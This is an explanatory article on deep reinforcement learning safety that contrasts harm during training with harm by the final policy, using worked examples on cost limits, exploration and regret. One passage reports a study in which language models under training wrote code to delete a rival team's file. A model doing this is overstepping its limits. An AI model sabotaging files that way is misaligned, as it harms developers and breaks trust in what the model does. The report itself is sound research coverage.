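# Safety During Training and Safety of the Final Policy in Deep Reinforcement Learning

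## How a deep reinforcement learning agent learns, and when it can do harm

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions, using a neural network to guide each choice. Researchers have used it to play video games and Go, to control robots and to train language models. The agent starts with little or no information about what its actions lead to. It learns this by trying them, and some do damage, such as driving a robot into a shelf or deleting a file. Safety during training concerns the harm the agent does while it learns. Training produces a rule for choosing actions, called the final policy, which the designer then puts to use. Safety of the final policy concerns the harm this rule does in use, which often has different causes, and an agent can do well on one kind of safety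 and badly on the other.

### The learning loop

A robot that has to carry boxes from a loading dock to a shelf repeats the same cycle several times a second. Its cameras and distance sensors produce an observation. The state is the whole situation at that moment, including whatever the sensors miss, such as a person behind a rack. The robot then takes an action, such as driving forward, turning or braking. The warehouse changes in response, and the designer's software computes a reward, a single number that rates what just happened. The reward might be +50 when the box reaches the shelf and −1 for every step, so that a quick delivery gets a higher total reward than a slow one. An episode is one run of the task, from the dock until the box arrives or time runs out.

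The policy is the rule that chooses the action from the observation. Training aims at the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all rewards still to come. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, writes the return from step t as

G(t) = R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + γ²R(t+3) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 50 that comes 100 steps later counts for about 18. Because later rewards still count, a robot can learn to take a detour now to make a delivery later. The choice of reward matters greatly for safety because the robot learns to maximize the discounted sum of rewards. If the reward covers only boxes and time, scratching a shelf doesn't change that sum, so the robot has no reason to avoid it.

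Learning consists of small changes to the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. In one family of methods, the network estimates the return that should follow each available action. Suppose it estimates 20 for driving forward from the dock. The robot drives forward, receives −1, and finds that the best estimate at its new position is 30. A better estimate for the first move is then −1 + 0.99 × 30 = 28.7, so the update shifts the weights to move the old estimate part of the way towards 28.7. In a second family, the network gives a probability for each action, and the update raises the probability of actions that brought more than the expected return and lowers that of actions that brought less. In both families the update comes after the experience, so the robot has already hit the shelf by the time the collision changes the weights.

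An agent that always took the action with the highest current estimate might never find a better one. Agents therefore explore by taking actions whose results are uncertain, to learn from them. The simplest exploration method, ε-greedy, is used with the first family. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action that looks best, and with probability ε it picks one at random. At ε = 0.05 and ten decisions a second, the warehouse robot would make a random move every two seconds on average.

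The second family needs no separate source of randomness, because the agent picks each action at random according to the network's probabilities. If the network gives driving forward a probability of 90 per cent and turning left 10 per cent, the robot turns left about one time in ten. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a guide to a widely used algorithm of this kind, describes how the randomness usually shrinks during training because the updates favour rewards that the agent has already found. This can leave the policy stuck with mediocre behaviour.

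Reinforcement learning can work without a neural network when the problem is small. A table with one entry for each pair of state and action is enough. For example, a grid of ten by ten cells with four possible moves needs 400 entries. No table could hold an entry for every possible camera image, and the robot will almost never see exactly the same image twice. A network makes learning from images possible because it generalises, so what the robot learns in one aisle also affects what it does in aisles it has not visited. For the same reason, an update meant to fix one situation can change behaviour in another, for better or worse.

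A deep reinforcement learning agent needs many trials to learn. A reward indicates how good the chosen action was, but not which action would have been right, and it may come long after the decision that earned it. The agent's behaviour also determines what data it sees next, so the data keep shifting as the policy changes. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) trained each agent for a million steps, even though the grids were no larger than ten by ten cells and episodes lasted at most 100 steps. For one of their two algorithms, they lowered the share of random actions linearly from 1.0 to 0.01 over the first 900,000 steps in all but one of the test worlds. An agent trained this way takes about 455,000 random actions in a single run, which do no harm on a simulated grid.

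A common measure of learning speed counts the steps on which the agent's policy falls short of the best possible one by more than a fixed margin (Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer, *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). By this measure, a slow learner is an agent that acts badly many times. Acting badly need not mean doing harm, since a robot that stands still all day scores poorly but hurts nobody. Where bad actions are dangerous, however, the number of harmful actions will tend to rise with the number of bad steps.

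### Training, evaluation and deployment

An agent goes through three phases. In training, the agent acts, explores and updates its network. In evaluation, the designer runs a policy without updating it, to measure how it behaves before release. In deployment, the policy does the job it was meant for.

Training and deployment differ in how the agent acts, as well as where. After training, designers often switch off exploration so that the policy always takes its top-rated action. Some definitions of safety cover only this version of the policy. *SafeAdapt* (2026), a paper on safe policy updates, defines a safe policy as one whose "deterministic (i.e. greedy) deployment" selects a safe action in every state where an unsafe action exists. A warehouse robot could meet that definition even if it hit people while taking random actions during training.

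Evaluation has two easily confused uses. Bista separates validation, in which the designer compares versions and adjusts settings, from the final evaluation, which tests a frozen policy on situations held back for that purpose. If the designer keeps adjusting the reward after seeing the final results, those situations become part of the design process, and a good score on them is no longer an unbiased estimate of how the policy will do elsewhere.

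Machine learning papers often use "testing time" or "test time", which can mean either evaluation or deployment. Leike and colleagues use "test environment" both ways in one paper. When they discuss agents that behave well only under supervision, the test environment is where designers check an agent before release, as opposed to "the actual deployment environment". When they discuss distribution shift a few pages later, it is whatever environment the agent meets after training, such as the real world for an agent trained in a simulator. A claim that a robot is "safe at test time" could therefore mean that it hit nothing in a hundred trial runs in an empty hall, or that it hits nothing on an ordinary working day with people around. From here on, "evaluation" means measurement before release and "deployment" means use after release, whatever term the original paper uses.

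On real equipment, training and deployment can overlap. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) point out in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* that many real systems have no separate training environment. A data centre's cooling plant, for example, may be too complex to simulate well, and there is no second plant to train on. All the data then come from the working system, so every exploratory action has real consequences for the plant the policy is supposed to look after, and the agent has to behave acceptably from its first day.

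### How the two concerns entered the literature

The best-known definition of safe reinforcement learning covers both training and deployment. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines it as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important to ensure reasonable performance or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Mohan and colleagues used almost the same wording eight years later. Because of the "and/or", a method that protects only one of the two phases still belongs to the field.

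The survey separates methods that change what the agent optimises, for instance by giving weight to the worst outcome as well as the average, from methods that change how it explores. This division does not follow the phases either, and García and Fernández noted that the first kind of method also alters exploration. One of their examples shows how the two phases can differ in practice. The winners of the helicopter task in a 2009 reinforcement learning competition started from networks that copied error-free teachers and allowed only slight changes to them, which also kept crashes down during learning. The competition scored performance only after the learning phase, so a rival that crashed far more often during learning could have tied with them if its final policy was equally good. García and Fernández observed that crashes during learning matter a good deal for a real helicopter that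 learns in the air.

A year later, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed five research problems about accidents, two of which correspond closely to the two phases. They used an imaginary office-cleaning robot as their example. Under "safe exploration", they asked how the robot could try out mopping strategies without ever putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They wrote that common exploration methods, such as ε-greedy, do nothing to avoid such dangers. Under "distributional shift", where the situations met later differ from those met in training, they asked what happens when strategies learned in an office are used on a factory floor.

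Yet Amodei and colleagues group both problems as undesirable behaviour "during the learning process". This grouping makes sense by cause, since the factory robot goes wrong because of what its training data lacked, but not by when people get hurt. The mop goes into the socket during training, while the factory accident happens after training ends. A remedy for the first problem, such as a rule against wet mops near sockets, would not help a robot that has never seen a conveyor belt.

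In 2017, Leike and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind built a separate test for each of the two problems. In the test for safe exploration, a robot that is not waterproof crosses an island to reach a goal. At every step it receives its distance to the nearest water, and it must keep this distance above zero "even during learning", so a single fall into the water in the first episode counts as a failure. In the test for distribution shift, the agent learns to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, and then has to cross a second map where the bridge has moved by one cell. The agent is required to avoid the lava only after training, since falling in during training is part of how it learns. Neither of the two standard algorithms that the researchers tried solved the full set of tests satisfactorily.

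In 2019, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues wrote that safety matters in operation and "also during exploratory learning phases", and they sorted recent methods by whether they keep the agent safe during training or only afterward. Some methods add a layer to the network that corrects unsafe actions, and an agent had learned a task this way without violating any constraints. Others let the agent violate constraints during training but produce a final policy that satisfies them. Most methods in both groups use the constrained Markov decision process, which models a task with limits on harm as well as a reward. To compare safety during training with safety in operation, the researchers proposed counting violations of each constraint separately and plotting the counts for both phases.

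Their classification puts constrained policy optimisation, an algorithm that Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, among the methods that violate constraints during training. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), a paper on industrial process control, instead lists it among methods that "address *training-time* safety" but take deployment for granted. The two papers thus give opposite impressions of what the algorithm protects.

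Views also differ on which phase researchers have neglected. *DEPLOY-RL* identifies the phase after training, when an operator must decide whether to let a trained policy run the plant, fall back on an ordinary controller or reject the policy altogether. For language models, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Missing Half* that the neglected phase is training. They gave models ordinary programming problems and ran the resulting code to compute the reward, as developers commonly do, but added background information that might prompt sabotage. In one case, the model read that a rival team's new system would make its own developer's achievements worthless, and its answer included a command to delete the rival's file. When the background information gave no hint of what to do, harmful code still appeared in 74.4 per cent of training runs with one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,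 and in 3.3 per cent with the least affected of the eight models. These results show that a language model can damage files before its release, but not how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke such behaviour.

The complaints are compatible because they come from fields with different habits. A robotics laboratory worries about broken robots and may give less thought to release, while a language-model developer releases its models to millions of people and may regard training as a private matter.

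In a comparison reported in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), a standard algorithm that learned from images spent roughly 50,000 steps on grass, which counted as unsafe, before it reached the best score on the task. Its final policy still drove onto the grass some of the time, because training had maximised the return and had not penalised grass as such. For any agent that learns by trial and error, we therefore need to ask how much harm it does during training and how much its final policy does in use.

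## Two different quantities: harm while learning and harm by the finished policy

Researchers usually record harm as a cost, a number kept apart from the reward. In the simplest scheme, the cost is 1 on any step where the agent hits something and 0 on every other step. The expected cost of an episode under a policy π is then the number of harmful steps in an average run:

J_C(π) = E[c(1) + c(2) + … + c(T)]

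Here c(t) is the cost at step t, T is the last step, and E is the average over all sources of randomness. A designer can also define a violation differently, for instance by the worst episode instead of the average.

An agent that trains for K episodes runs a series of policies π₁, π₂, …, π_K, since the updates keep changing the network. Its harm during training is the sum over all of them:

Harm during training = J_C(π₁) + J_C(π₂) + … + J_C(π_K)

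Each π_k is the rule the agent really followed in episode k, random actions included. After training, the designer hands over a final policy. If people use it N times, then

Harm in use = N × J_C^use(π_final)

The label "use" means that the expected cost must apply to the conditions in which people use the policy. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car, which has to cope with cities, weather and seasons it didn't train in. A crash rate from the training roads may therefore be the wrong number for the second formula.

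The final policy may be nearly identical to π_K, the last policy the agent ran in training, but π_K contributes only one of the K terms in the first sum. The final policy determines the entire second sum. Suppose a car crashes 1,000 times while it learns, and its final policy crashes once per 100,000 trips on average. Over a billion trips, the final policy causes 10,000 crashes, ten times as many as in training. The two totals are equal at 100 million trips. If the fleet makes only 100,000 trips in total, the final policy causes one crash on average, so almost all the harm happens in training.

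With these numbers, a developer who expects a billion trips could accept another 1,000 crashes in training if doing so halved the failure rate, because that would prevent 5,000 crashes later. This calculation counts all crashes equally, but a crash on a closed track with nobody aboard may deserve less weight than one on a public road. The developer can count the crashes in training but, before release, can only estimate the failure rate in use. To be 95 per cent confident that this rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 trial trips without a crash.

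### Measuring both in experiments

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed reporting the two quantities separately. They built Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move among hazards and fragile objects. For the final policy, they reported the expected cost per episode and compared it with a limit. For training, they reported the cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the number of steps taken. They chose a measure that covers all of the agent's experience because separate test runs with exploration switched off miss the harm that exploration causes.

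A cost rate is convenient for comparing runs of different lengths, but it can hide harm. If an agent does all its damage in the first million steps and then trains for nine million more without incident, its cost rate falls to a tenth of what it was after the first million, while the total damage stays the same. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a much longer run could "average away" early failures. Multiplying the rate by the number of steps recovers the total cost.

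Harm is often concentrated early in training. On Safety Gym tasks, *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested several standard algorithms, including two designed to respect a cost limit. Those two repeatedly broke the limit, especially early in training. The expected cost of the final policy would not include these violations.

The choice of measure can change which algorithm ranks as safer. Ray and colleagues trained TRPO and PPO with an adjustable penalty for cost and compared them with plain PPO, which had no penalty. The final policies of penalized TRPO exceeded the cost limit by an amount equal to 1.8 per cent of plain PPO's excess, compared with 2.6 per cent for penalized PPO. Over the whole of training, however, penalized PPO had the lower cost rate, at 24.5 per cent of plain PPO's, compared with 26.5 per cent for penalized TRPO. These differences are small and come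 from three runs per task, so they don't show that either algorithm is better.

Papers still differ in which quantity they measure. *SHAPO* (2026), a paper on safer policy updates, reports the cost rate for some tasks and the total number of failures in training for others. *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, a benchmark, does not cover safe exploration during training, although researchers could study it with the software. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024) freezes the policy after each stage of training and runs it for ten episodes to estimate its cost. This tracks the safety of successive policies but doesn't count what happened in the training episodes themselves.

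### Walking along a cliff

*Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) describes a grid world where two agents do very different amounts of harm while learning and none afterwards. The grid has 4 rows and 12 columns. Each agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. It can move up, down, left or right. Each move brings a reward of −1, except that stepping into the cliff brings −100 and returns the agent to the start without ending the episode. While learning, both agents use ε-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1.

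Sutton and Barto compared two algorithms on this grid, Q-learning and SARSA. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect after action a in state s. After each move, both shift the old estimate part of the way towards a target:

Q-learning target = r + γ × (highest Q(s′, b) over all actions b)

SARSA target = r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the agent actually takes there. SARSA stands for state, action, reward, state, action. The warehouse robot's update in the previous section, which moved an estimate from 20 towards 28.7, used the Q-learning rule.

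Q-learning estimates the returns of a policy that always takes the best action, even though the agent doesn't always do so while it explores. On the grid, this policy takes the shortest path, which goes up one cell, along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal in 13 moves. One of the four possible moves leads over the cliff from the start, where it is the move to the right, and from each of the ten cells directly above the cliff. The agent moves at random one time in ten, and a quarter of those moves go over the edge, so it falls from each of these eleven cells with probability 0.025. It therefore falls at least once in about 24 per cent of episodes (1 − 0.975¹¹), whereas the same policy never falls with exploration switched off.

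SARSA learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid because its target uses the value of whichever action the agent takes next, whereas Q-learning's target always uses the value of the best action. In a cell above the cliff that is six moves from the goal, the best action has a value of −6, and a step down has a value of about −113 (−100 for the fall and −13 for the shortest path from the start). The agent steps down one time in 40, which lowers SARSA's average target by about 2.7 points. The reduction adds up to about 27 points over ten such cells in a row, but moving up one row to avoid them adds only two moves.

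A route along the top row takes 17 moves. Its main danger is in the first cell, where a random move to the right still goes over the cliff. With exploration on, the edge path averages a return of about −45 and the top route about −20, counting only the falls and the moves of a clean run. At the fall rates these returns imply, the 500 episodes that Sutton and Barto ran for each algorithm would bring about 160 falls on the edge path and about 13 on the top route, not counting falls before each agent has learned its route. With exploration off, as in use, neither route leads to falls, and the edge path has the better return (−13 versus −17).

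*Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) describes this as a general property of algorithms that learn the value of their own behaviour. Such an agent takes the losses from exploration into account and tends to avoid places where exploring is dangerous. How far it stays away depends on how much it explores. *On-Policy Learning*, a textbook section on SARSA, gives an example in which the best first move changes with the exploration rate. With 20 per cent random actions, SARSA learns a value of 9.27 for going right and 7.90 for going up. With 10 per cent, the values are 13.04 and 13.95. Q-learning favours going up at either rate.

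On the cliff, the one-row detour is no longer worthwhile once fewer than about 0.75% of moves are random, because the expected loss from falls is then smaller than the two moves the detour adds. If exploration fades to zero, SARSA therefore ends up on the edge path too. Singh and colleagues proved that SARSA converges to the optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state while the share of random actions shrinks to zero, and the step sizes shrink suitably. One schedule that works sets the share of random actions in a state to c/n, where n is the number of visits to that state and c is between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that the estimates are stored in a table, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

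SARSA is cautious because of its own random moves, so its caution fades as exploration is reduced to zero. If the designer instead holds exploration at 10 per cent and switches it off abruptly at the end, the final policy takes the longer route along the top. This adds four moves per trip on the training grid, but it may be worthwhile elsewhere. Suppose the policy is used on a slippery floor, where one move in a hundred goes in a random direction. The agent would then fall on about 2.7 per cent of trips along the edge and about 0.25 per cent of trips along the top.

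*On-Policy Learning* also separates the two phases. It recommends SARSA for an agent that explores while deployed, and suggests that Q-learning may suit an agent that learns offline and then acts without exploring. The suggestion about Q-learning is sound when mistakes during training do no harm and the conditions of use match those of training.

### Four combinations

Q-learning on the cliff is an example of unsafe training that ends in a safe final policy. The agent needs random moves to learn, and those moves cause the falls.

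The opposite case, safe training with an unsafe final policy, can arise when an agent learns only from records. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) studies systems that learn what to recommend from an older system's logs. Training harms no one because the learner takes no actions. But the logs contain nothing about new items, and if the learner overestimates their value, it recommends them too often. When conventional methods encouraged new choices, the resulting policies sometimes did considerably worse than the old system, which is what the paper means by "unsafe". A method that guaranteed safety from the logs alone tended not to recommend anything new, even where the old system performed poorly. Removing a safety filter, which replaces unsafe actions, after training can also leave the final policy unsafe.

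Both training and the final policy can be safe when the agent starts with enough knowledge. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), a real race car started with a policy trained on a fixed set of recorded data, then improved it by driving. The car stayed within its cost limit throughout learning and ended with a policy close to the best possible. Since the last policies in training were within the limit, there is good evidence that the final one is safe under the same conditions, but not that it is safe under others.

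When nothing in training discourages harm, both the training and the final policy are unsafe. Ray and colleagues trained plain PPO and TRPO on rewards that contained no information about hazards. Both algorithms had high cost rates during training, and their final policies were well over the cost limit. More training doesn't make such an agent safer, since running through a hazard is often the quickest way to the reward.

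### Cumulative and simple regret

An agent that avoids losses while it learns may learn less. The clearest mathematical results on this come from bandit problems, which are learning problems with a single state. The agent faces several options, called arms after the levers of slot machines. Each pull of an arm gives a random reward between 0 and 1, and each arm has its own unknown average reward. After n pulls, the agent recommends one arm.

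Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, compare two measures of loss. Let μ* be the average reward of the best arm, I_t the arm pulled in round t, and J_n the arm recommended at the end. Then

Cumulative regret: R_n = (μ* − μ(I₁)) + (μ* − μ(I₂)) + … + (μ* − μ(I_n))

Simple regret: r_n = μ* − μ(J_n)

Cumulative regret measures the agent's total loss while learning, and simple regret measures the loss each time its final recommendation is used. Bubeck and colleagues illustrate the difference with two kinds of trial. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, the participants are ill, so every wrong treatment matters and cumulative regret should be low. A cosmetics company testing several formulas for a cream cares only about the quality of the product it finally sells.

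Their theorem concerns arms that pay either 1 or 0. Suppose an algorithm guarantees that its expected cumulative regret stays below a constant times some function f(n), whatever the arms' success rates are. Take any set of three or more arms whose success rates all differ and are all below 1. Then for some ordering of these arms,

E[r_n] ≥ (Δ/2) × e^(−D·f(n))

where Δ is the gap between the best arm and the second best, and D is a constant that depends on the arms. The ordering matters because an algorithm that always picks the second arm would be right whenever the best arm happened to be there. The smaller f(n) is, the larger the simple regret must be. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), a survey, puts the result in one line: the simple regret is at least e^(−C·R_n), with a constant C that depends on the arms.

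The proof considers a case where the best arm, by chance, gives no reward on its first few pulls. An algorithm with low cumulative regret must soon stop pulling it, because if the arm really were worthless, each further pull would be a loss. The algorithm then never gathers the evidence that would correct its mistake. An arm that gives a reward half the time has a 1 in 128 chance of giving none on its first seven pulls. If the worst arm has also given no reward so far, the algorithm cannot tell the two apart and may well recommend the wrong one. Pulling every arm many more times would make this confusion far rarer, but would also cause many more losses during learning.

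The best algorithms for cumulative regret let it grow only as fast as ln n. By the theorem, their simple regret can shrink no faster than a power of n, such as 1/n². Pulling all arms equally often makes cumulative regret grow in proportion to n, but simple regret then shrinks exponentially. The well-known algorithm UCB has a setting, α, that controls how much it explores. In Bubeck and colleagues' bounds, raising α from 2 to 3 increases the main term of the cumulative regret by 50% and improves the simple regret from the order of 1/n² to 1/n⁴.

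A careful learner can still end up with a good choice. If the agent recommends each arm with a probability equal to its share of the pulls, its expected simple regret is its expected cumulative regret divided by n, so when one is low, the other is too. The theorem concerns how fast the remaining error vanishes, and it matters only for large n. For moderate n, Bubeck and colleagues found that UCB can make better final choices than pulling every arm equally often, particularly with many arms, because it soon concentrates on the promising ones.

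Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021), in *Beyond No Regret*, proved that a similar trade-off exists in reinforcement learning with many states. In their example, the agent starts in a state with two actions. The better action usually leads to a good state, but with a small probability p it leads to a second state. The worse action always leads to the second state. To act well, the agent has to learn what to do in both the good state and the second state. An agent that keeps its regret low mostly takes the better action, so it reaches the second state in only a fraction p of its episodes. For p = 0.01, it needs about 100 times as many episodes to learn the right response there as an agent that deliberately takes the worse action.

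The second state could be a skid on an icy road. A car that avoids ice during training gets little practice at recovering from skids, but it would still skid on one trip in a hundred, or ten million times over a billion trips.

### How far this applies to harm

Regret measures lost reward, and an agent can lose reward without doing harm, so the theorems don't automatically apply to cost. An agent can also learn about a danger without suffering it. In the island test described earlier, for example, the robot receives its distance to the water at every step. In a bandit problem, by contrast, the agent can learn about an arm only by pulling it.

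The theorem does apply if trying an option is the only way to find out how harmful it is. If the reward is 1 when a pull does no harm and 0 when it does, cumulative regret counts the harm done in training beyond what the least harmful option would have caused, and simple regret measures the excess harm of the final choice. But the theorem requires all success rates to be below 1, which here means that every option sometimes does harm, so it doesn't cover problems with a perfectly safe option, such as stopping the robot. The theorem also concerns agents that try to minimise harm, while many safe reinforcement learning methods only have to keep it under a limit.

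Experiments with deep reinforcement learning show that caution has a downside, but they mostly measure it as lost reward. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* reports that its algorithm was the only one of three to stay safe throughout learning, and that one task showed a trade-off between safety and performance. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, the Sauté RL algorithm was much safer than the standard ones but earned far less reward during training. A policy that collects less reward isn't necessarily more dangerous, so these results don't show that careful training makes the final policy more harmful.

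The amount of reward lost to safety isn't fixed either. *SHAPO* changed how Sauté RL updates its policy. On one of the Safety Gym tasks where Sauté RL's reward had suffered in the 2023 experiments, this change lowered its safety cost further without reducing its return. Even if the best possible algorithms must trade reward for safety, weaker ones may have room to improve both.

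## What counts as a violation

The designer needs a requirement that an episode, a policy or a whole training run either meets or breaks, because adding up the harm in training and in use doesn't show whether an agent was safe. Researchers use several such requirements, and the same training run can meet some and break others.

### A task with a limit on cost

Most of these requirements build on the constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a cost limit d. The task is to find the policy π that will

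maximise E[r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T)]

subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

As before, J_C(π) is the expected cost of an episode. For the warehouse robot, the reward could count deliveries and the cost could count bumps, with a limit of 25 bumps per episode on average. A task can also have several costs, each with its own limit, such as a limit on bumping into shelves and a stricter limit on bumping into people.

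Papers differ on how to count late harm. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) discounts later costs in the same way as later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts for less than 1 per cent of one at the start. Xu and colleagues leave costs undiscounted, which fits better when a late collision does as much harm as an early one.

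### One number or two

A designer could instead merge the two numbers into a single reward, r − λc. The penalty coefficient λ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of harm. If each step has a reward of −1, then λ = 2 makes a bump as bad as two extra steps.

The theoretical case for a single number comes from Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that maximising the expected sum of one reward can express any goal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out which preferences satisfy this claim. Four of their conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility, and a fifth concerns how preferences carry over from one step to the next. Independence, one of the four axioms, requires that anyone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate.

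A limit on expected cost can break independence. Suppose the warehouse robot can take a short route, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 50, or a long route, with a reward of 5 and no cost. If it has to commit to one route, a limit of 25 rules out the short one. Now suppose half of customers cancel before the robot sets off. The short route's expected cost falls to 25, which is within the limit. Its expected reward is 5, compared with 2.5 for the long route. The designer should now choose the short route, even though cancelled orders have no bearing on which route is better. Anyone who finds independence compelling will see this as a reason to subtract a penalty for harm from the reward instead of setting a limit.

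There are also practical reasons to use penalties. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue for constraints in *Position*, but grant that penalties work with ordinary training software and suit harms that have no clear threshold.

The main objection to penalties is that nobody knows the right coefficient beforehand. As Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) point out in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, it depends on where each action leads, which the agent has yet to learn. Designers therefore try one value after another, with a full training run for each. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, where a network had to do without half of its parameters, the search took seven runs. For a robot that learns on real equipment, each extra run would cause more collisions.

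Sometimes no penalty coefficient works. In the example of the two routes, the best policy within the limit takes each route half the time, for an average cost of 25 and an average reward of 7.5. With a penalty coefficient of λ, the short route is worth 10 − 50λ and the long one 5. If λ is below 0.1, the robot always takes the short route and breaks the limit. If λ is above 0.1, it always takes the long route and earns less reward than it could within the limit. At exactly 0.1, both routes score 5, so the half-and-half policy scores no higher than always taking the short route. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, demonstrates the same failure in a task with two states. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues demonstrate it for a patrol robot that has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions.

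Penalties can do more if the agent tracks its accumulated cost. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds this cost to the state and penalises episodes that exceed the limit, which can make the penalised task equivalent to one with a constraint on the worst cases. A harsher version, which *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) attributes to earlier work, sets the reward to minus infinity once the accumulated cost exceeds the limit, so that the agent aims never to exceed it.

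Ramirez and colleagues also argue that constraints improve accountability. A developer who raises a cost limit from 25 to 40 has visibly relaxed a requirement, while lowering λ has the same effect but can look like routine tuning. This is a good reason to state a limit even when training uses a penalty, because outsiders can check it against the log. Stating a limit doesn't make the policy any safer in new conditions, though. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a model may meet a constraint on its training data and break it in deployment, and note that penalties have the same weakness.

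### Four requirements and two logs

Let C be the total cost of one episode. A constrained Markov decision process usually limits the expected cost, E[C] ≤ d. Three other requirements are common.

A limit on the probability of failure has the form P(failure) ≤ δ. In Wachi and colleagues' version, an episode fails if the agent enters an unsafe state at any step. A designer could also count an episode as a failure when C exceeds d. Algorithms rarely handle this probability directly. Some instead limit the expected number of unsafe steps per episode, which is never smaller than the probability of at least one unsafe step. An average of 0.01 unsafe steps per episode therefore guarantees that at most 1 per cent of episodes contain any, but with an average of 25, every episode could contain some.

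A limit on conditional value at risk, or CVaR, caps the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst 5 per cent. The related value at risk is the cost at which that group begins, so at most 5 per cent of episodes exceed it.

A per-step limit requires c(t) ≤ ξ at every step t, with probability 1. Wachi and colleagues link this requirement to planetary exploration and medical treatment, where researchers want safety throughout learning. The limit ξ can change from step to step, as a speed limit does along a road.

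Two hypothetical logs of 100 episodes show how much the verdict can depend on which of these requirements is used. In the steady log, every episode has a total cost of 25. In the disaster log, 99 episodes have zero cost and one has a total cost of 2,500. Each episode has 1,000 steps, and the costs in the steady log come one unit at a time.

| Requirement | Steady log | Disaster log |
|---|---|---|
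| Average cost of at most 25 | 25, met | 25, met |
| At most 5% of episodes cost more than 25 | 0%, met | 1%, met |
| At most 0.5% of episodes cost more than 25 | 0%, met | 1%, broken |
| At most 5% of episodes have any cost | 100%, broken | 1%, met |
| Worst 5% of episodes cost at most 25 on average | 25, met | 500, broken |
| No step costs more than 1 | 1, met | at least 2.5, broken |

Which log is safer depends on what the costs represent. If a cost of 1 is a scuff on a shelf and 2,500 is a crushed foot, most people would choose the steady log. But if any cost means an injury, the steady log has an injury in every episode and the disaster log has one in only a single episode.

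The definition of CVaR matters when many episodes have the same cost. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) defines it as the average of all outcomes at or above the value at risk. In the disaster log, the value at risk at 5 per cent is 0, so this formula would average all 100 episodes and give 25 again. Averaging only the five worst episodes gives 500.

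A disaster log of 100 episodes can also miss a real risk. If the policy has a 1 per cent chance of disaster in each episode, there is a 37 per cent chance that another 100 episodes will contain no disasters, and the policy would then appear harmless under any requirement.

A milder version of this disagreement appears in real results. Eckel and colleagues built a task called Circle2D, in which the agent tries to get close to the centre of a circle and incurs a cost of 1 for each step in a forbidden zone. On one level of the task, with a cost limit of 5, the final policies from constrained policy optimisation (CPO) had an average cost of 4.94 over all episodes and 6.35 over the worse half. These policies meet the limit if it applies to expected cost, but violate it if it applies to the average of the worse half.

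An average can hide more violations in language models, where costs can be negative. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which trains a model on separate human judgements of helpfulness and harm, started from the requirement that every response be safe. Since this was hard to guarantee, it limited the expected cost instead. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give an example with a limit of 0 and two responses that cost −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model passes, although the second response is unsafe because its cost is above 0. In their experiment, a model's average cost was already below the limit while nearly half of its responses were unsafe, and further training under the average limit didn't make it safer.

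Peng and colleagues fix this by counting every negative cost as 0. Limiting the average cost to 0 then requires every response to be safe. Training with this rule reduced the number of unsafe responses.

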